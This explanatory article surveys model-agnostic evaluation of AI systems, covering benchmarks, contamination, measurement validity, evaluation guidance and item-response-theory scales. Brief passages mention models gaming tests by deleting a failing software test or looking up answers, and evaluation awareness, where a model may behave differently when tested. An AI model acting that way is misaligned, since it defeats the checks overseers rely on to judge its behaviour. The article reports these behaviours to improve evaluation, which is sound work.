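# Model-agnostic evaluation of AI systems and whether it survives rapid change in foundation models

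## What it means for an evaluation not to depend on the model

Model-agnostic evaluation tests AI systems with tasks, scoring and reporting that do not rely on facts about one particular model. A written chemistry exam is model-agnostic, unlike a test that looks for one pattern of activity inside one company's network, because anyone can give the exam to any model that reads text and mark the answers with the same key. The aim is results that people can compare across developers and over time. How far evaluators can achieve this is in dispute, because developers keep replacing their models, and a test written for one generation may measure the next one badly.

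### Models, systems and a single run

A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data and then adapted to many uses. The best-known kind is the language model, which *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) treats as a box that takes in text and outputs text. People rarely use a language model on its own. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a model consists of its trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and its architecture (the arrangement of calculations that uses them). A system is the model plus other components, including an interface and, in practice, often instructions, search tools and filters. The paper cites the Chinese AlienChat case, in which a court convicted an application's developers of producing obscene material and placed the fault with the system, because its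 added components had led the underlying model to produce it.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a scoring rule. *Inspect*, an open-source testing framework from the UK AI Security Institute, divides the work among a dataset, a solver and a scorer. One of its sample items describes Hannah and Noah on a patio with a sweater in a bucket. Noah leaves, and Hannah moves the sweater to the pantry. The model has to answer where Hannah will look for the sweater, and the dataset holds the target answer, "pantry". In this example, the solver turns the item into a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning, collects the answer and then has the model review it. The scorer, which here is also a language model (an "LLM judge"), compares the final answer with the target. The reported score is usually the share of items answered correctly. An evaluator can repeat the run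 on another developer's model by changing one name in the command.

That number still applies only to the conditions under which it was measured. *Best Practice*, guidance issued in 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to run several trials per item because a model's outputs vary even at the setting meant to remove randomness. It also asks them to record the model version, the prompts, the settings and the company serving the model, since the same model can have materially different capabilities when served by different providers. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) sorts these details into the identity of the tested system (name, version, architecture) and its operating context (tools, settings, limits on computation),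 and a change in either can change the score.

### Four points at which the model can enter

Suppose an evaluator gives the same 100-question exam to two models. Model A scores 80% and model B scores 90%. This comparison can depend on facts about particular models through the access the test requires, the rule for marking answers, the scale of the result, or the conclusion someone draws.

The exam requires only what *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) calls black-box access, which means the evaluator can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the model's probabilities for possible next words. White-box access gives full access to the model, including the right to train it further. Black-box tests work on the widest range of models, but they can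 miss abilities a model doesn't display. For example, if a safety filter blocked twelve of model A's answers, its 80% score partly reflects the filter.

The International Network says the criteria, rubrics and graders should always be comparable, but it is less strict about prompts. An evaluator who wants to know whether a prompt works better for one model than another should hold prompts constant. An evaluator who wants to know what each model is capable of may need to adapt them, because a prompt that suits model B may reveal little about what model A can do. The 80% and the 90% could therefore come from one answer key and two different prompts, and the comparison would still be fair for some purposes. Using an LLM as the judge complicates this, because a model then forms part of the marking rule. Carro and colleagues recommend that the judge should not be the tested model or come from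 the same family, since models tend to favour their own output.

Percentage correct can be calculated without reference to any other model. It does depend on the items, and equal gains need not mean equal progress. Going from 80% to 90% halves the errors, while going from 50% to 60% removes a fifth of them. Other scales depend on which models are included. A rank can change when a new model joins the list, and estimates of question difficulty can depend on the models used to make them. In *New Report* (February 2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology used the results of 22 language models to estimate how difficult each question was in GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of science questions. Chemistry questions came out as especially difficult, and the estimates were only weakly related to the question writers' own difficulty labels. A scale built on those estimates reflects what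 was difficult for those 22 models, and a later group might order the questions differently.

The conclusion is where most of the trouble lies. NIST separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the larger population of similar questions. As benchmark accuracy, 80% and 90% need only an allowance for variation between trials. As generalized accuracy, they are estimates from a sample. With one trial per question, the usual standard error is the standard deviation of the marks divided by the square root of the number of questions, which gives about 4 percentage points for model A and 3 for model B. The 95% intervals run from roughly 72% to 88% and from 84% to 96%, so they overlap. If we treat the two results as independent, the gap of 10 points has a margin of about 9.8, which barely excludes zero. (Comparing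 the models question by question would usually narrow the margin, because both answered the same items.)

Neither figure measures the next model, C. An evaluator can give C the same questions and mark its answers with the same key, but forecasting its score from those of A and B requires a further assumption about how successive models resemble one another. Interpreting C's eventual score in the same way as B's requires assuming that the exam still measures the same ability in C. An evaluation can therefore be model-agnostic in its access, marking and scale and still support conclusions about only A and B.

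### Why evaluators want independence

The original motive for model-agnostic evaluation was to compare models from different developers. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) based its CheckList method on black-box testing from software engineering, so that teams could share tests and apply them to models without access to their data or structure. Two years later, Liang and colleagues ran 30 models from 12 organisations under common conditions in HELM. Before then, the average model had results on 17.9% of HELM's core scenarios, and HELM raised that share to 96.0%.

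Common conditions matter because small details of the setup can affect scores more than real differences between models do. Liang and colleagues found that changes in prompting could move one model's accuracy on one scenario from 30% to 80%, five times the gap between A and B. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), which introduces a shared database covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, notes that different software frameworks still produce different scores for nominally identical evaluations. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes an automatic warning when reported scores for the same model, benchmark and metric differ by more than 5% of the metric's range. If a second laboratory reported 86% for model A, that would trigger the warning and put more than half of B's lead in doubt.

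Another reason to make a test model-agnostic is that evaluators can then prepare its scenarios once and use them for many models, instead of rebuilding the test for each. HELM's 4,939 runs cost $38,001 in fees for commercial models and took about 19,500 GPU hours for open ones, not counting the labour of choosing and preparing the scenarios.

Outside evaluators often have to rely on tests that use only inputs and outputs. Charnock and colleagues report that these evaluators frequently receive only black-box access, and have days rather than weeks to work. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that such access remains at the developer's discretion. These constraints are a practical argument for input-output tests, but a limited one, because both works hold that high-stakes questions may call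 for access to internals. Charnock and colleagues also expect deeper access to reduce the number of dangerous capabilities that evaluators miss.

Lawmakers need rules that outlast any product. The passage of the EU's AI Act reproduced in *AI Act Documents* describes general-purpose models by their generality and their competence across many distinct tasks, so the category still applies after a company retires a model. Any test the rules require must be just as durable. NIST is building a testing service along these lines, *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, which accepts any model that fits its programming interface and meets its criteria, applies the same data and metrics to all of them, and keeps the test data hidden. NIST (2026) launched the programme in July with three tests and results from a single model, so it cannot yet be used to compare models. NIST also cautions people not to expect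 results on its tasks to resemble results on new data and tasks.

### A framework that names the principle

Research on hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce fluent but false statements, includes a deliberate attempt to make evaluation independent of particular models. Researchers compare hallucination detectors on model answers labelled true or false, and some earlier collections stored answers that particular models had produced. *Towards Unification of Hallucination Detection and Fact Verification for Large Language Models* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2025) argues that such a collection becomes an archive of older models' answers as new models arrive, a problem it calls "model obsolescence". The collection also cannot show how a detector performs on a model released later. The paper's framework, UniFact, therefore has "Model-Agnosticism via On-the-Fly Generation" as its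 first design principle.

For each item, UniFact stores a factual question, the accepted answers and supporting evidence, but no model output. When an evaluator chooses a target model, the software asks that model the question and records its answer and any internal signals the detectors need. A judge model, Qwen-2.5-32B, checks the answer against the stored references and labels it. Each detector then predicts the label. Four students reviewed the judge's labels on 1,602 answers and agreed with 97.42% of the "hallucination" labels and 99.02% of the rest.

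Generating fresh answers solves the problem of stale outputs, and it leaves the other kinds of dependence largely in place. Several of the detectors read internal states, so nobody can run them on a model that is available only through inputs and outputs. The marking rule rests on one fixed judge, and that judge belongs to the same family as one of the two models in the experiments, Qwen2.5-14B. (The stored references leave it less room for favouritism than an unaided judge would have.)

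The findings also changed with the model. Su and colleagues scored detectors by the area under the curve, which is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen false answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen true one; guessing gives 0.5. A detector called MIND, which uses signals from the model's final layer, scored 0.80 on the PopQA questions when the answers came from Llama-3.1-8B but only 0.56 when they came from Qwen2.5-14B. On questions that require two linked facts, it scored higher for Qwen (0.72) than for Llama (0.57). An evaluator can reuse the framework on a third model, but the best detector may differ. The questions also come from published datasets that later models may have trained on, which is another reason the claim that on-the-fly generation secures the framework's "perpetual relevance" is too strong.

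### Contamination, saturation and replacement

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. If model B's developer had unknowingly collected 50 of the 100 exam questions with their answers, B could score 90% by recalling those 50 and correctly answering 40 of the other 50. Its score on unseen questions would then be 80%, no better than A's overall score. Keeping the test data hidden reduces this risk, but a developer can still train on material that resembles the test, which is a separate problem.

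A benchmark is saturated when it can no longer distinguish between the best models. Model C can beat B by at most 10 points on the exam, however much more capable it is. If C and its successor D score 98% and 99%, they differ by one question. The test is still model-agnostic at that stage, but it is no longer informative about the models people most want to compare.

Replacement by newer models is the third threat, and it can affect even a sound test. Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, describe a commercial question-answering system that handles 5.3 million interactions a month and whose operators needed a way to replace its underlying model. They compared candidates on correctness, refusals and style, using a limited number of human judgements to calibrate the automated scores. The old model's results could set the standard, but each candidate still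 had to be tested against it. Replacement also makes old results harder to check, because independent replication requires stable access to the superseded model, as Charnock and colleagues point out. If a retired model served as the judge or helped to set the scale, evaluators may also lose part of their means of scoring.

Researchers disagree about what can stay constant under these pressures. Some hold that the rules for defining, running and reporting a measurement last even when individual tests stop being useful. Others use item response theory to place old and new models on one scale, estimated from many models' scores. The theory relates the chance of a correct answer to the test-taker's ability and the item's difficulty. A rival proposal defines the scale by what tasks demand, so that the meaning of a level does not depend on which models are available. A more modest view is that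 absolute scores may not last, but rankings carry over if every model has had equal preparation for the test. The most sceptical view is that every system has to be tested anew. *Beyond Static Snapshots* (2026) comes close to this view in calling for continuous evaluation during training and for test inputs drawn from real use.

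## The view that rules of measurement last even when tests do not

Some researchers and standards bodies expect contamination and saturation to make any particular benchmark useless eventually, but they expect the rules for building tests and interpreting scores to last. Similarly, an old chemistry exam is useless once every student has seen the answer key, but the reasons for hiding the key, marking all papers alike and allowing for luck still hold. *Will today’s evaluation methods still be relevant in 5-10 years* (hamel.dev, 2025) argues from a practitioner's perspective that prompting tricks may become obsolete, but that even with perfect models people would still have to check that the models were solving the right problem.

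Six rules recur in this literature. Evaluators should define the property before they choose a test, argue that the test measures it, report uncertainty, give every model a fair chance to show its ability, record the full configuration, and limit their claims to what they tested.

### The case from measurement theory

Psychologists and education researchers have long had to measure things they can't observe directly, such as anxiety or reading ability. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai et al., 2025) argues that AI evaluators face the same problem and should borrow these fields' procedure, which has four levels. The background concept is the various meanings people attach to a phrase like "safe medical advice". The systematized concept is an explicit definition, for example advice that directs a person to the right level of care and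 omits no urgent warning. The measurement instrument is a set of test cases with a marking rubric, and the measurements are the marks that individual answers receive. Wallach and colleagues think AI evaluators too often go straight from the background concept to the instrument, which leaves them without a definition to judge the instrument against.

The definition of safe advice above doesn't mention any model. If every leading system scored 99% on the test cases, or if the cases leaked into training data, evaluators could write harder or fresher cases for the same definition. They could also run the old and new cases on models whose scores still differ on both sets, and see whether the results agree. Being able to replace the cases while keeping the definition is the main reason to think the rules can survive a change of models, but it's only possible if someone wrote the definition down.

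Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, add that validity belongs to a claim rather than to a test. A score on a mathematics benchmark may be good evidence that a model can solve similar problems but poor evidence that it can reason in general. They take several kinds of validity from psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement: whether the items cover the subject, whether scores agree with an outcome of interest, whether they reflect the underlying ability, whether the result holds in other settings, and what happens when people act on it. A modest claim needs support on only some of these points, so evaluators can choose which evidence to collect based on the claim they want to make.

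### What the official guidance requires

According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first best-practice document in July 2026. The document is for third-party evaluators who run existing, automatically marked tests. The network left out several subjects, including AI agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, and the interpretation of results.

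The network drew on NIST AI 800-2, which covers similar topics for developers and deployers as well as outside evaluators. NIST announced its release as a voluntary draft in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* on 30 January 2026 and accepted comments until 31 March. It still appears to be a draft, since the network cited the January version in July and NIST's list of updates showed no final version in early December. Its nine practices cover setting objectives, selecting benchmarks, running and debugging the evaluation, statistical analysis, sharing data and reporting "qualified claims".

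Both documents begin with defining the property to be measured. The network advises evaluators to decide first why they are testing, since comparing products and judging the risk of cyberattacks require different tests. They should then write an operational definition of their choosing, list what it excludes, and separate any components that a single score would obscure. This can be difficult in practice because, as hamel.dev points out, people often can't state what they want from a model until they have seen it work. The network partly allows for this by letting evaluators revise a marking rubric after seeing early outputs, as long as they document each change and the reason for it.

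To argue for construct validity, evaluators have to explain why the tasks and metrics fit the definition, compare the benchmark with others that measure similar things, and discuss its limitations. The network also recommends reading the items by hand where possible, and reading transcripts, because a model can score highly without solving the task by finding the answers online or deleting a failing software test. Automatic marking may gradually lead evaluators to test whatever a machine can mark easily, so the network wants them to check automatic marks against human judgements on a representative sample. It sets no threshold for how much evidence of validity is enough.

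Both bodies recommend expressing uncertainty with standard errors or confidence intervals, a rule that has stayed the same while the method for following it improves. NIST's draft identifies two sources of variation, the randomness of a model's outputs and the choice of test items. NIST's February report on 22 models found that generalized linear mixed models, a family of statistical models that can represent both sources, often measure the uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

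Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) objects that an average can hide the kind of uncertainty users care about. Suppose two AI agents each succeed on 70% of attempts at 100 tasks. The first always solves the same 70 tasks and fails the other 30, so its operators can learn which tasks not to give it. The second has a 70% chance of solving each task. If the evaluator runs each task five times, as the Princeton researchers did, the first agent solves 70 tasks on all five runs and the second only about 17 (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.168). In more than 500 benchmark runs of 14 models, the researchers found that accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025 while reliability improved only marginally, though they call the findings preliminary. They want NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement rather than an optional setting.

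To test every model fairly, evaluators adjust prompts and settings until the test reflects what the model can do, a process called capability elicitation. In doing so, they risk tuning the setup to the test questions themselves. The network recommends splitting the items into three separate sets, with two to five items for exploration, typically 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the reported score. These shares are rules of thumb, and an evaluator with a very large set can use a smaller share for tuning.

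Splitting a small set of questions makes the final comparison less precise. If the evaluator of models A and B kept only 25 of the 100 exam questions for the final score, and the models still scored about 80% and 90%, the margin of error on the 10-point gap would double from about 9.8 points to about 19.6. The evaluator could no longer say with any confidence that B was better. Two of the rules conflict here, and the guidance leaves the evaluator to decide which matters more.

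The network asks evaluators to record the model version, prompts, provider, code version, reasoning effort (how much computation a model spends before answering) and whether safeguards were on. It also advises them to keep full logs and to compare early results with the developer's published scores to catch a faulty setup. That check is sensible, but it makes the outside evaluator rely a little on the developer whose model is being tested.

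*Every Eval Ever*, the shared database, gives such records a common format. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* describes its four blocks: who produced the result and how, which model they tested and how they accessed it, the generation settings, and how to interpret the scores. These details matter because two runs of supposedly the same test can produce scores up to 20 points apart. Researchers at Hugging Face, for example, found conflicting scores for one LLaMA model on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. They concluded that the scores came from different harnesses, the software that runs a test and marks it. The database keeps conflicting results visible, along with their settings. When the project's team re-ran models on HELM tasks, the results mostly matched the official ones, and the team traced the exceptions to defects in procedure. However,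 contributors can leave fields blank, which shows that information is missing but doesn't help readers recover it.

The remaining rule limits the claim to what the evaluator tested. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, reports that NIST warns in its draft against generalizing benchmark results beyond their intended scope, and considers automated benchmarks most suitable for tasks that are structured, verifiable and stable over time. The network wants a precise definition partly to limit later claims, but it treats interpretation as out of scope and so offers no procedure for checking those claims. This gap is significant because an evaluator can do everything else correctly and still overstate what the results show.

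### From exam marks to medical advice

Suppose a model scores 90% on multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams, and a company concludes that its health chatbot gives safe advice. That conclusion depends on several intermediate claims, each of which needs more evidence than the one before.

| Claim | Further evidence it needs | Does the exam supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| The model answered 90% of these questions correctly | A correct answer key and a record of the configuration | Yes |
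| It would score about 90% on new questions of the same kind | Representative items, a margin of error and no contamination | Only if the evaluator checked |
| It can apply medical knowledge | Similar results when the wording and format change | In part |
| The chatbot advises people well | Results from conversations with people describing symptoms | No |
| Its advice is safe | The frequency and severity of harmful errors | No |

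The argument breaks at the move from applying medical knowledge to advising people. An exam question describes the patient in a tidy paragraph, includes the relevant findings and lists the right answer among the options. A person with a headache may not think to mention a stiff neck, so the chatbot has to ask about it, and the person then has to understand the reply and act on it. None of this happens in the exam. Even a score of 100% would leave the claim about advice unsupported. (The company is also offering a system, with its own instructions and filters, while the exam tested a model.)

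Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) tested this step in *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions*. They gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked them to identify possible conditions and decide what kind of care to seek. Language models given the scenarios directly identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases. People who used the same models for help did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was no better than a control group using whatever other methods they liked. The models dated from 2024 and newer ones may well be more helpful, but a higher exam score would not be good evidence of that.

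Judging safety requires evidence of how severe a system's errors are, as well as how frequent. Two chatbots could have the same accuracy, each wrong in 10% of conversations, while one suggests unnecessary appointments and the other tells people with symptoms of a heart attack to rest. Researchers at Princeton University make the same point about agents, and recommend reporting worst-case outcomes and the severity of failures alongside average performance.

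An exam pass is weaker grounds for letting a model work with patients than for letting a doctor practise. A doctor who passes has usually also done supervised clinical work, and examiners can assume that a human candidate knows how to hold a conversation. We can't assume either about a model that passes. The company could still claim that its model is good at exam-style medical questions, which is useful to know when deciding whether a trial with patients is worth running.

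### How far practice follows the rules

*Measuring What Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading machine learning and language processing conferences. Twenty-nine expert reviewers recorded what each benchmark was supposed to measure, how its creators chose the tasks and marked the answers, and what evidence they gave for their claims. About 78% of the benchmark papers defined the property being measured, but nearly half of those definitions concerned properties whose meaning is contested. Just over half offered evidence of construct validity. About 27% of the benchmarks relied on convenience sampling, meaning their creators used items that were easy to obtain rather than items chosen to represent the subject. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

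The last figure is the most surprising, because a basic standard error takes almost no work to calculate once the evaluator has the score for each item. The shortfall in defining properties like reasoning is easier to excuse, because that is much harder. The review covers how researchers design and publish benchmarks, not how laboratories or governments run them. It also predates the 2026 guidance, so it can't show whether that guidance has helped. The network does seem to have learned from the review, since several of its instructions on definition and validity closely follow the review's checklist.

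Records of individual results are worse. IBM Research reports that, in the data collected for *Every Eval Ever*, model providers identified the platform serving their model 2% of the time. They disclosed important settings such as temperature, which controls the randomness of outputs, less than 25% of the time. The platform can affect how well a model performs, so for most of these results, readers can't rule out that it caused a gap between two scores.

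Evaluators neglect these practices partly because they take money and time. Running every task five times multiplies the computing bill by about five, and experts have to spend time checking the automatic marking. The network says it is an open question which practices evaluators with few resources should put first.

### Whether such rules can settle a dispute

A sceptic could accept all six rules and still complain that they are too general to decide anything. Suppose one laboratory tests a model with a standard prompt and reports 70%, while another spends a week on elicitation and reports 85%. Both define the property they are measuring, give uncertainty intervals and publish their settings. Either could be right under the network's guidance, depending on its purpose. Two regulators with different definitions of "safe" could also follow every rule and reach opposite verdicts on the same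 product.

In law, the rules for evaluating AI are deliberately general. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, note that Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk to use "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" without specifying what those are. They find American guidance similarly general, and attribute this to the speed of change, which would soon make detailed rules obsolete. The drawback, in their view, is that providers have to work out the details while the methods are still in dispute. Providers also have an interest in how those details are settled. NIST is taking a similar approach in a newer draft, AI 200-2, which ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes as a four-stage method for organizations to build their own evaluations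 instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests.

*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) sets more specific rules. It fixes eight dimensions for every system, including capability, safety and human oversight, and lets the tests under each dimension vary. Evaluators convert the results to bands from 0 to 4, and certain results override the rest. For example, an unsafe-action rate of 20% or more puts the system in the lowest band for safety, and contamination of 40% or more voids a benchmark's result. Such cut-offs can settle disputes, but someone has to justify choosing 20% rather than 10%, and Raza and colleagues acknowledge that the framework still needs to be validated in real deployments. The framework's details may also become outdated quickly. Its primary test of knowledge is MMLU, which El Filali and Bedar had described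 earlier the same year as effectively solved by leading models.

A better reply to the sceptic is that general rules can narrow a dispute without ending it. For the 70% and 85% scores, the published settings show that one laboratory measured performance with a standard prompt and the other measured it after tuning, so a buyer can ask which is closer to the intended use. Researchers could explain the LLaMA disagreement once they knew which harness had produced each score. The rules also exclude some claims altogether. The company's claim about its chatbot fails under any reasonable definition of safe advice, because no patient took part in the test. The remaining disagreement is often about purposes or values, such as how much harm is tolerable, which no rule of measurement could resolve. Wallach and colleagues see an advantage in separating the question of what a test should measure from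 the question of how to measure it, since people without technical training can then join the debate about the first.

The general rules have also lasted better than their details. Evaluators had no reasoning-effort setting to record in 2022, and the network now lists it, but the instruction to record whatever affects the score is the same. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is a more serious difficulty. Evaluators usually assume that a model's behaviour during a test is evidence of its behaviour elsewhere. The network advises them to report any awareness that a model expresses, and admits that a model may be aware without expressing it. Researchers are still working out how to measure unexpressed awareness. If models often behaved differently when tested, an evaluator could follow all six current rules and still be wrong about how the models behave in ordinary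 use.

The reply to the sceptic is therefore strongest against bad claims and weaker when two sound tests disagree about how capable a model is. The laboratories might still agree on which of several models is best, which is why some researchers trust rankings more than absolute scores. But the rules alone provide no common scale for comparing the results of an expired test with those of its replacement.

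## The view that many models' scores can define one common scale

Item response theory can supply the missing common scale. Psychologists developed it for educational tests. It estimates the candidates' ability and the questions' difficulty together, which lets examiners compare candidates who took different tests. Researchers who apply it to AI want to place an expired benchmark, its replacement and every model tested on either one on the same scale.

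### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

The simplest version gives each model a single number for its ability, written θ, and each item a single number for its difficulty, written b. The chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between the two:

P(correct) = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The logistic function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. A model has a 50% chance of answering an item correctly if its ability equals the item's difficulty, a 73% chance if its ability is one unit above the difficulty, and a 27% chance if it is one unit below. Statisticians call this the one-parameter form because each item has only one parameter, its difficulty.

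Some questions separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than others, so the two-parameter form adds a discrimination, a, for each item:

P(correct) = σ(a(θ − b))

If a is 2, the 73% and 27% become 88% and 12%. If a is close to zero, every model has about a 50% chance whatever its ability, so the item is useless for comparing them. In the one-parameter form, all items discriminate equally. Versions with more parameters add a floor for lucky guesses, such as 25% on a question with four options, and a ceiling below 100% for items that even the strongest models miss.

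Evaluators don't know the abilities, difficulties and discriminations at the start. They estimate them by calibration, which means collecting many models' answers to the same items and finding the values that make those answers most probable. Suppose a model gets an item of difficulty 0 right and an item of difficulty 1 wrong, and both items have a discrimination of 1. An ability of 0.5 gives these results a probability of 0.62 × 0.62, or about 0.39. Any other ability gives a lower probability, so 0.5 is the best estimate.

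Multiplying the two probabilities is valid only under local independence, the assumption that once we know a model's ability, its success on one item gives no further information about its success on another. Language models can easily violate this assumption. If model B from the earlier example had memorised 50 of the 100 exam questions, those 50 correct answers would share a cause unrelated to ability, but the calculation would still count them as 50 separate pieces of evidence. Mistakes that several models share can also distort the estimates.

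When two models have answered the same items, the one-parameter form ranks them in the same order as percentage correct. The theory is more useful when they have answered different items, because 70% on a hard set can indicate more ability than 90% on an easy one.

Calibration can also expose faulty items. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) collected 114 models' answers to 20,986 items and looked for items on which stronger models were less likely to agree with the answer key. Subjective questions aside, GPT-5.4 classified the keys of 95% of the 200 most suspicious items as wrong. One key marked as correct the claim that women are expected to take the lead in business meetings in Japan. The 95% partly reflects agreement among strong models, because GPT-5.4 pooled the judgements of several of them.

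### Choosing questions for a new model

Once evaluators have calibrated a set of items, a new model doesn't have to answer all of them. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, adapted a method from computerised school exams that picks each question on the basis of the previous answers. It relies on a measure called Fisher information, which for the two-parameter form is

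I = a² × p × (1 − p)

where p is the model's chance of answering correctly. The product p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the chance is even and about 0.05 when it is 95%, so a question the model will almost certainly get right is about a fifth as informative as one it has an even chance of getting right. Doubling an item's discrimination quadruples the information at that even point.

Every model starts with the same item. The software estimates the model's ability from the answer, picks the unused item that is most informative at that ability, gives it to the model, and updates the estimate. A correct answer generally leads to a harder item and a wrong answer to an easier one. The test ends after a set number of items, or when the estimate is precise enough. In one demonstration, the test needed about 20 items to reach the required precision for a model early in its training, and more than 80 for the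 same model midway through.

Hofmann and colleagues calibrated six benchmarks on 102 language models from a public leaderboard. They then tested six other models, using 61 to 94 versions of each saved at different points in training. Rank distance in the table is the gap between a model's rank on one benchmark and its rank on another that targets the same capability. Variation is how much the result changes from one saved version to the next. Lower values are better for both.

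| Method | Rank distance, 10 items | Rank distance, 500 items | Variation, 10 items | Variation, 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage correct, random items | 20.0 | 9.1 | 29.0 | 10.2 |
| Estimated ability, random items | 14.1 | 8.4 | 18.2 | 10.9 |
| Estimated ability, adaptive items | 10.1 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 4.9 |

Ten well-chosen items did nearly as well as 500 random ones. With 500 items, adaptive testing hardly improved the rankings, but it halved the variation. It also avoided bad questions, because these tend to have low discrimination. A random set of 100 MMLU items contained 0.75 mislabelled ones on average, compared with 0.01 for an adaptive set.

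The method can also make a benchmark last longer. Over the final 30% of one model's training, its percentage correct on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, stopped rising, but its estimated ability continued to climb. This works only while the benchmark still has harder items. Items that no model in the calibration group answered correctly all receive the same maximum difficulty, so a much stronger model soon reaches items that the scale doesn't rank by difficulty. Hofmann and colleagues therefore recommend recalibrating regularly with newer models.

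### From single questions to whole benchmarks

Item response theory needs a record of every answer, and for many benchmarks only the overall score is available. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by treating each benchmark as if it were one large item. Their formula, the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index, is

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty. The slope is steep if all the tasks are about equally hard, because models then go from failing most of them to passing most of them within a short range of capability.

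The paper gives GPT-4, released in March 2023, a capability of 1.60, and GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting a capability of 2.65. On a hypothetical benchmark with difficulty 2.0 and slope 3, GPT-4's predicted score is σ(3 × −0.40) = σ(−1.2), or about 23%. GPT-5's is σ(3 × 0.65) = σ(1.95), or about 88%.

Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the 6,802 possible combinations of 179 models and 38 benchmarks, after excluding models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. The software searched for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimised the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. This usually took a few seconds.

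Gaps in the table don't prevent comparison as long as there are enough overlaps. Early data from Epoch AI, the research organisation that publishes the index, show how this works with three mathematics benchmarks. Llama 2-7B, a small model from 2023, scored 17% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. GPT-5 scored 91% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition problems, and 27% on the much harder FrontierMath. These two models have no test in common in the data, but GPT-4o mini took both GSM8K (91%) and OTIS Mock AIME (7%). Its scores show that the competition problems are much harder than the word problems, so GPT-5 ranks well above GPT-4o mini, which in turn ranks well above Llama 2-7B. Their index values were about 150, 126 and 98. A score of 7% is weak evidence on its own, so the method depends on results from many other models and benchmarks. If evaluators retired a benchmark before enough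 models had taken both it and its successor, the connection between older and newer scores would be lost.

The scores determine only the relative sizes of the gaps between capabilities and difficulties. If we add 1 to every capability and difficulty, GPT-4 moves to 2.60, GPT-5 to 3.65 and the invented benchmark to 3.0, but every prediction stays the same. The predictions also stay the same if we double all the capabilities and difficulties and halve the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore had to choose a zero and a unit, and they set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common-sense reasoning, to 0 and its slope to 1. The published index instead fixes the scale with two models, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150.

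GPT-5 is now far behind the leaders. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in November that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on Epoch's index, which puts it further above GPT-5 than GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The index now draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI. Epoch also switched this year to a Bayesian method, which estimates a range of plausible values for each capability. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says this gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty. However, the method has a weakness in handling perfect scores. The S-curve approaches 100% without reaching it, so no finite capability produces a perfect score, and the analyst has to substitute a slightly lower figure. Tim H (2026) pointed out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the choice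 of figure affects the results.

A common scale can track progress for longer than any one benchmark can. On the paper's scale, the best models gained about 0.55 units a year, and the rate seems to have risen from 0.35 to 0.69 in spring 2024, some months before reasoning models appeared. WinoGrande couldn't have shown this, because recent models all do very well on it, and neither could FrontierMath, because early models all score zero. The method for detecting such changes needs care, because in simulations with no acceleration it still reported one 38% of the time on average.

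### How well the formula predicts scores

R², the share of the variation in scores that the predictions account for, averaged 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. The typical error was about 10 percentage points. This is impressive for a formula with one number per model, but not accurate enough to replace running a particular test when a model's score on it matters.

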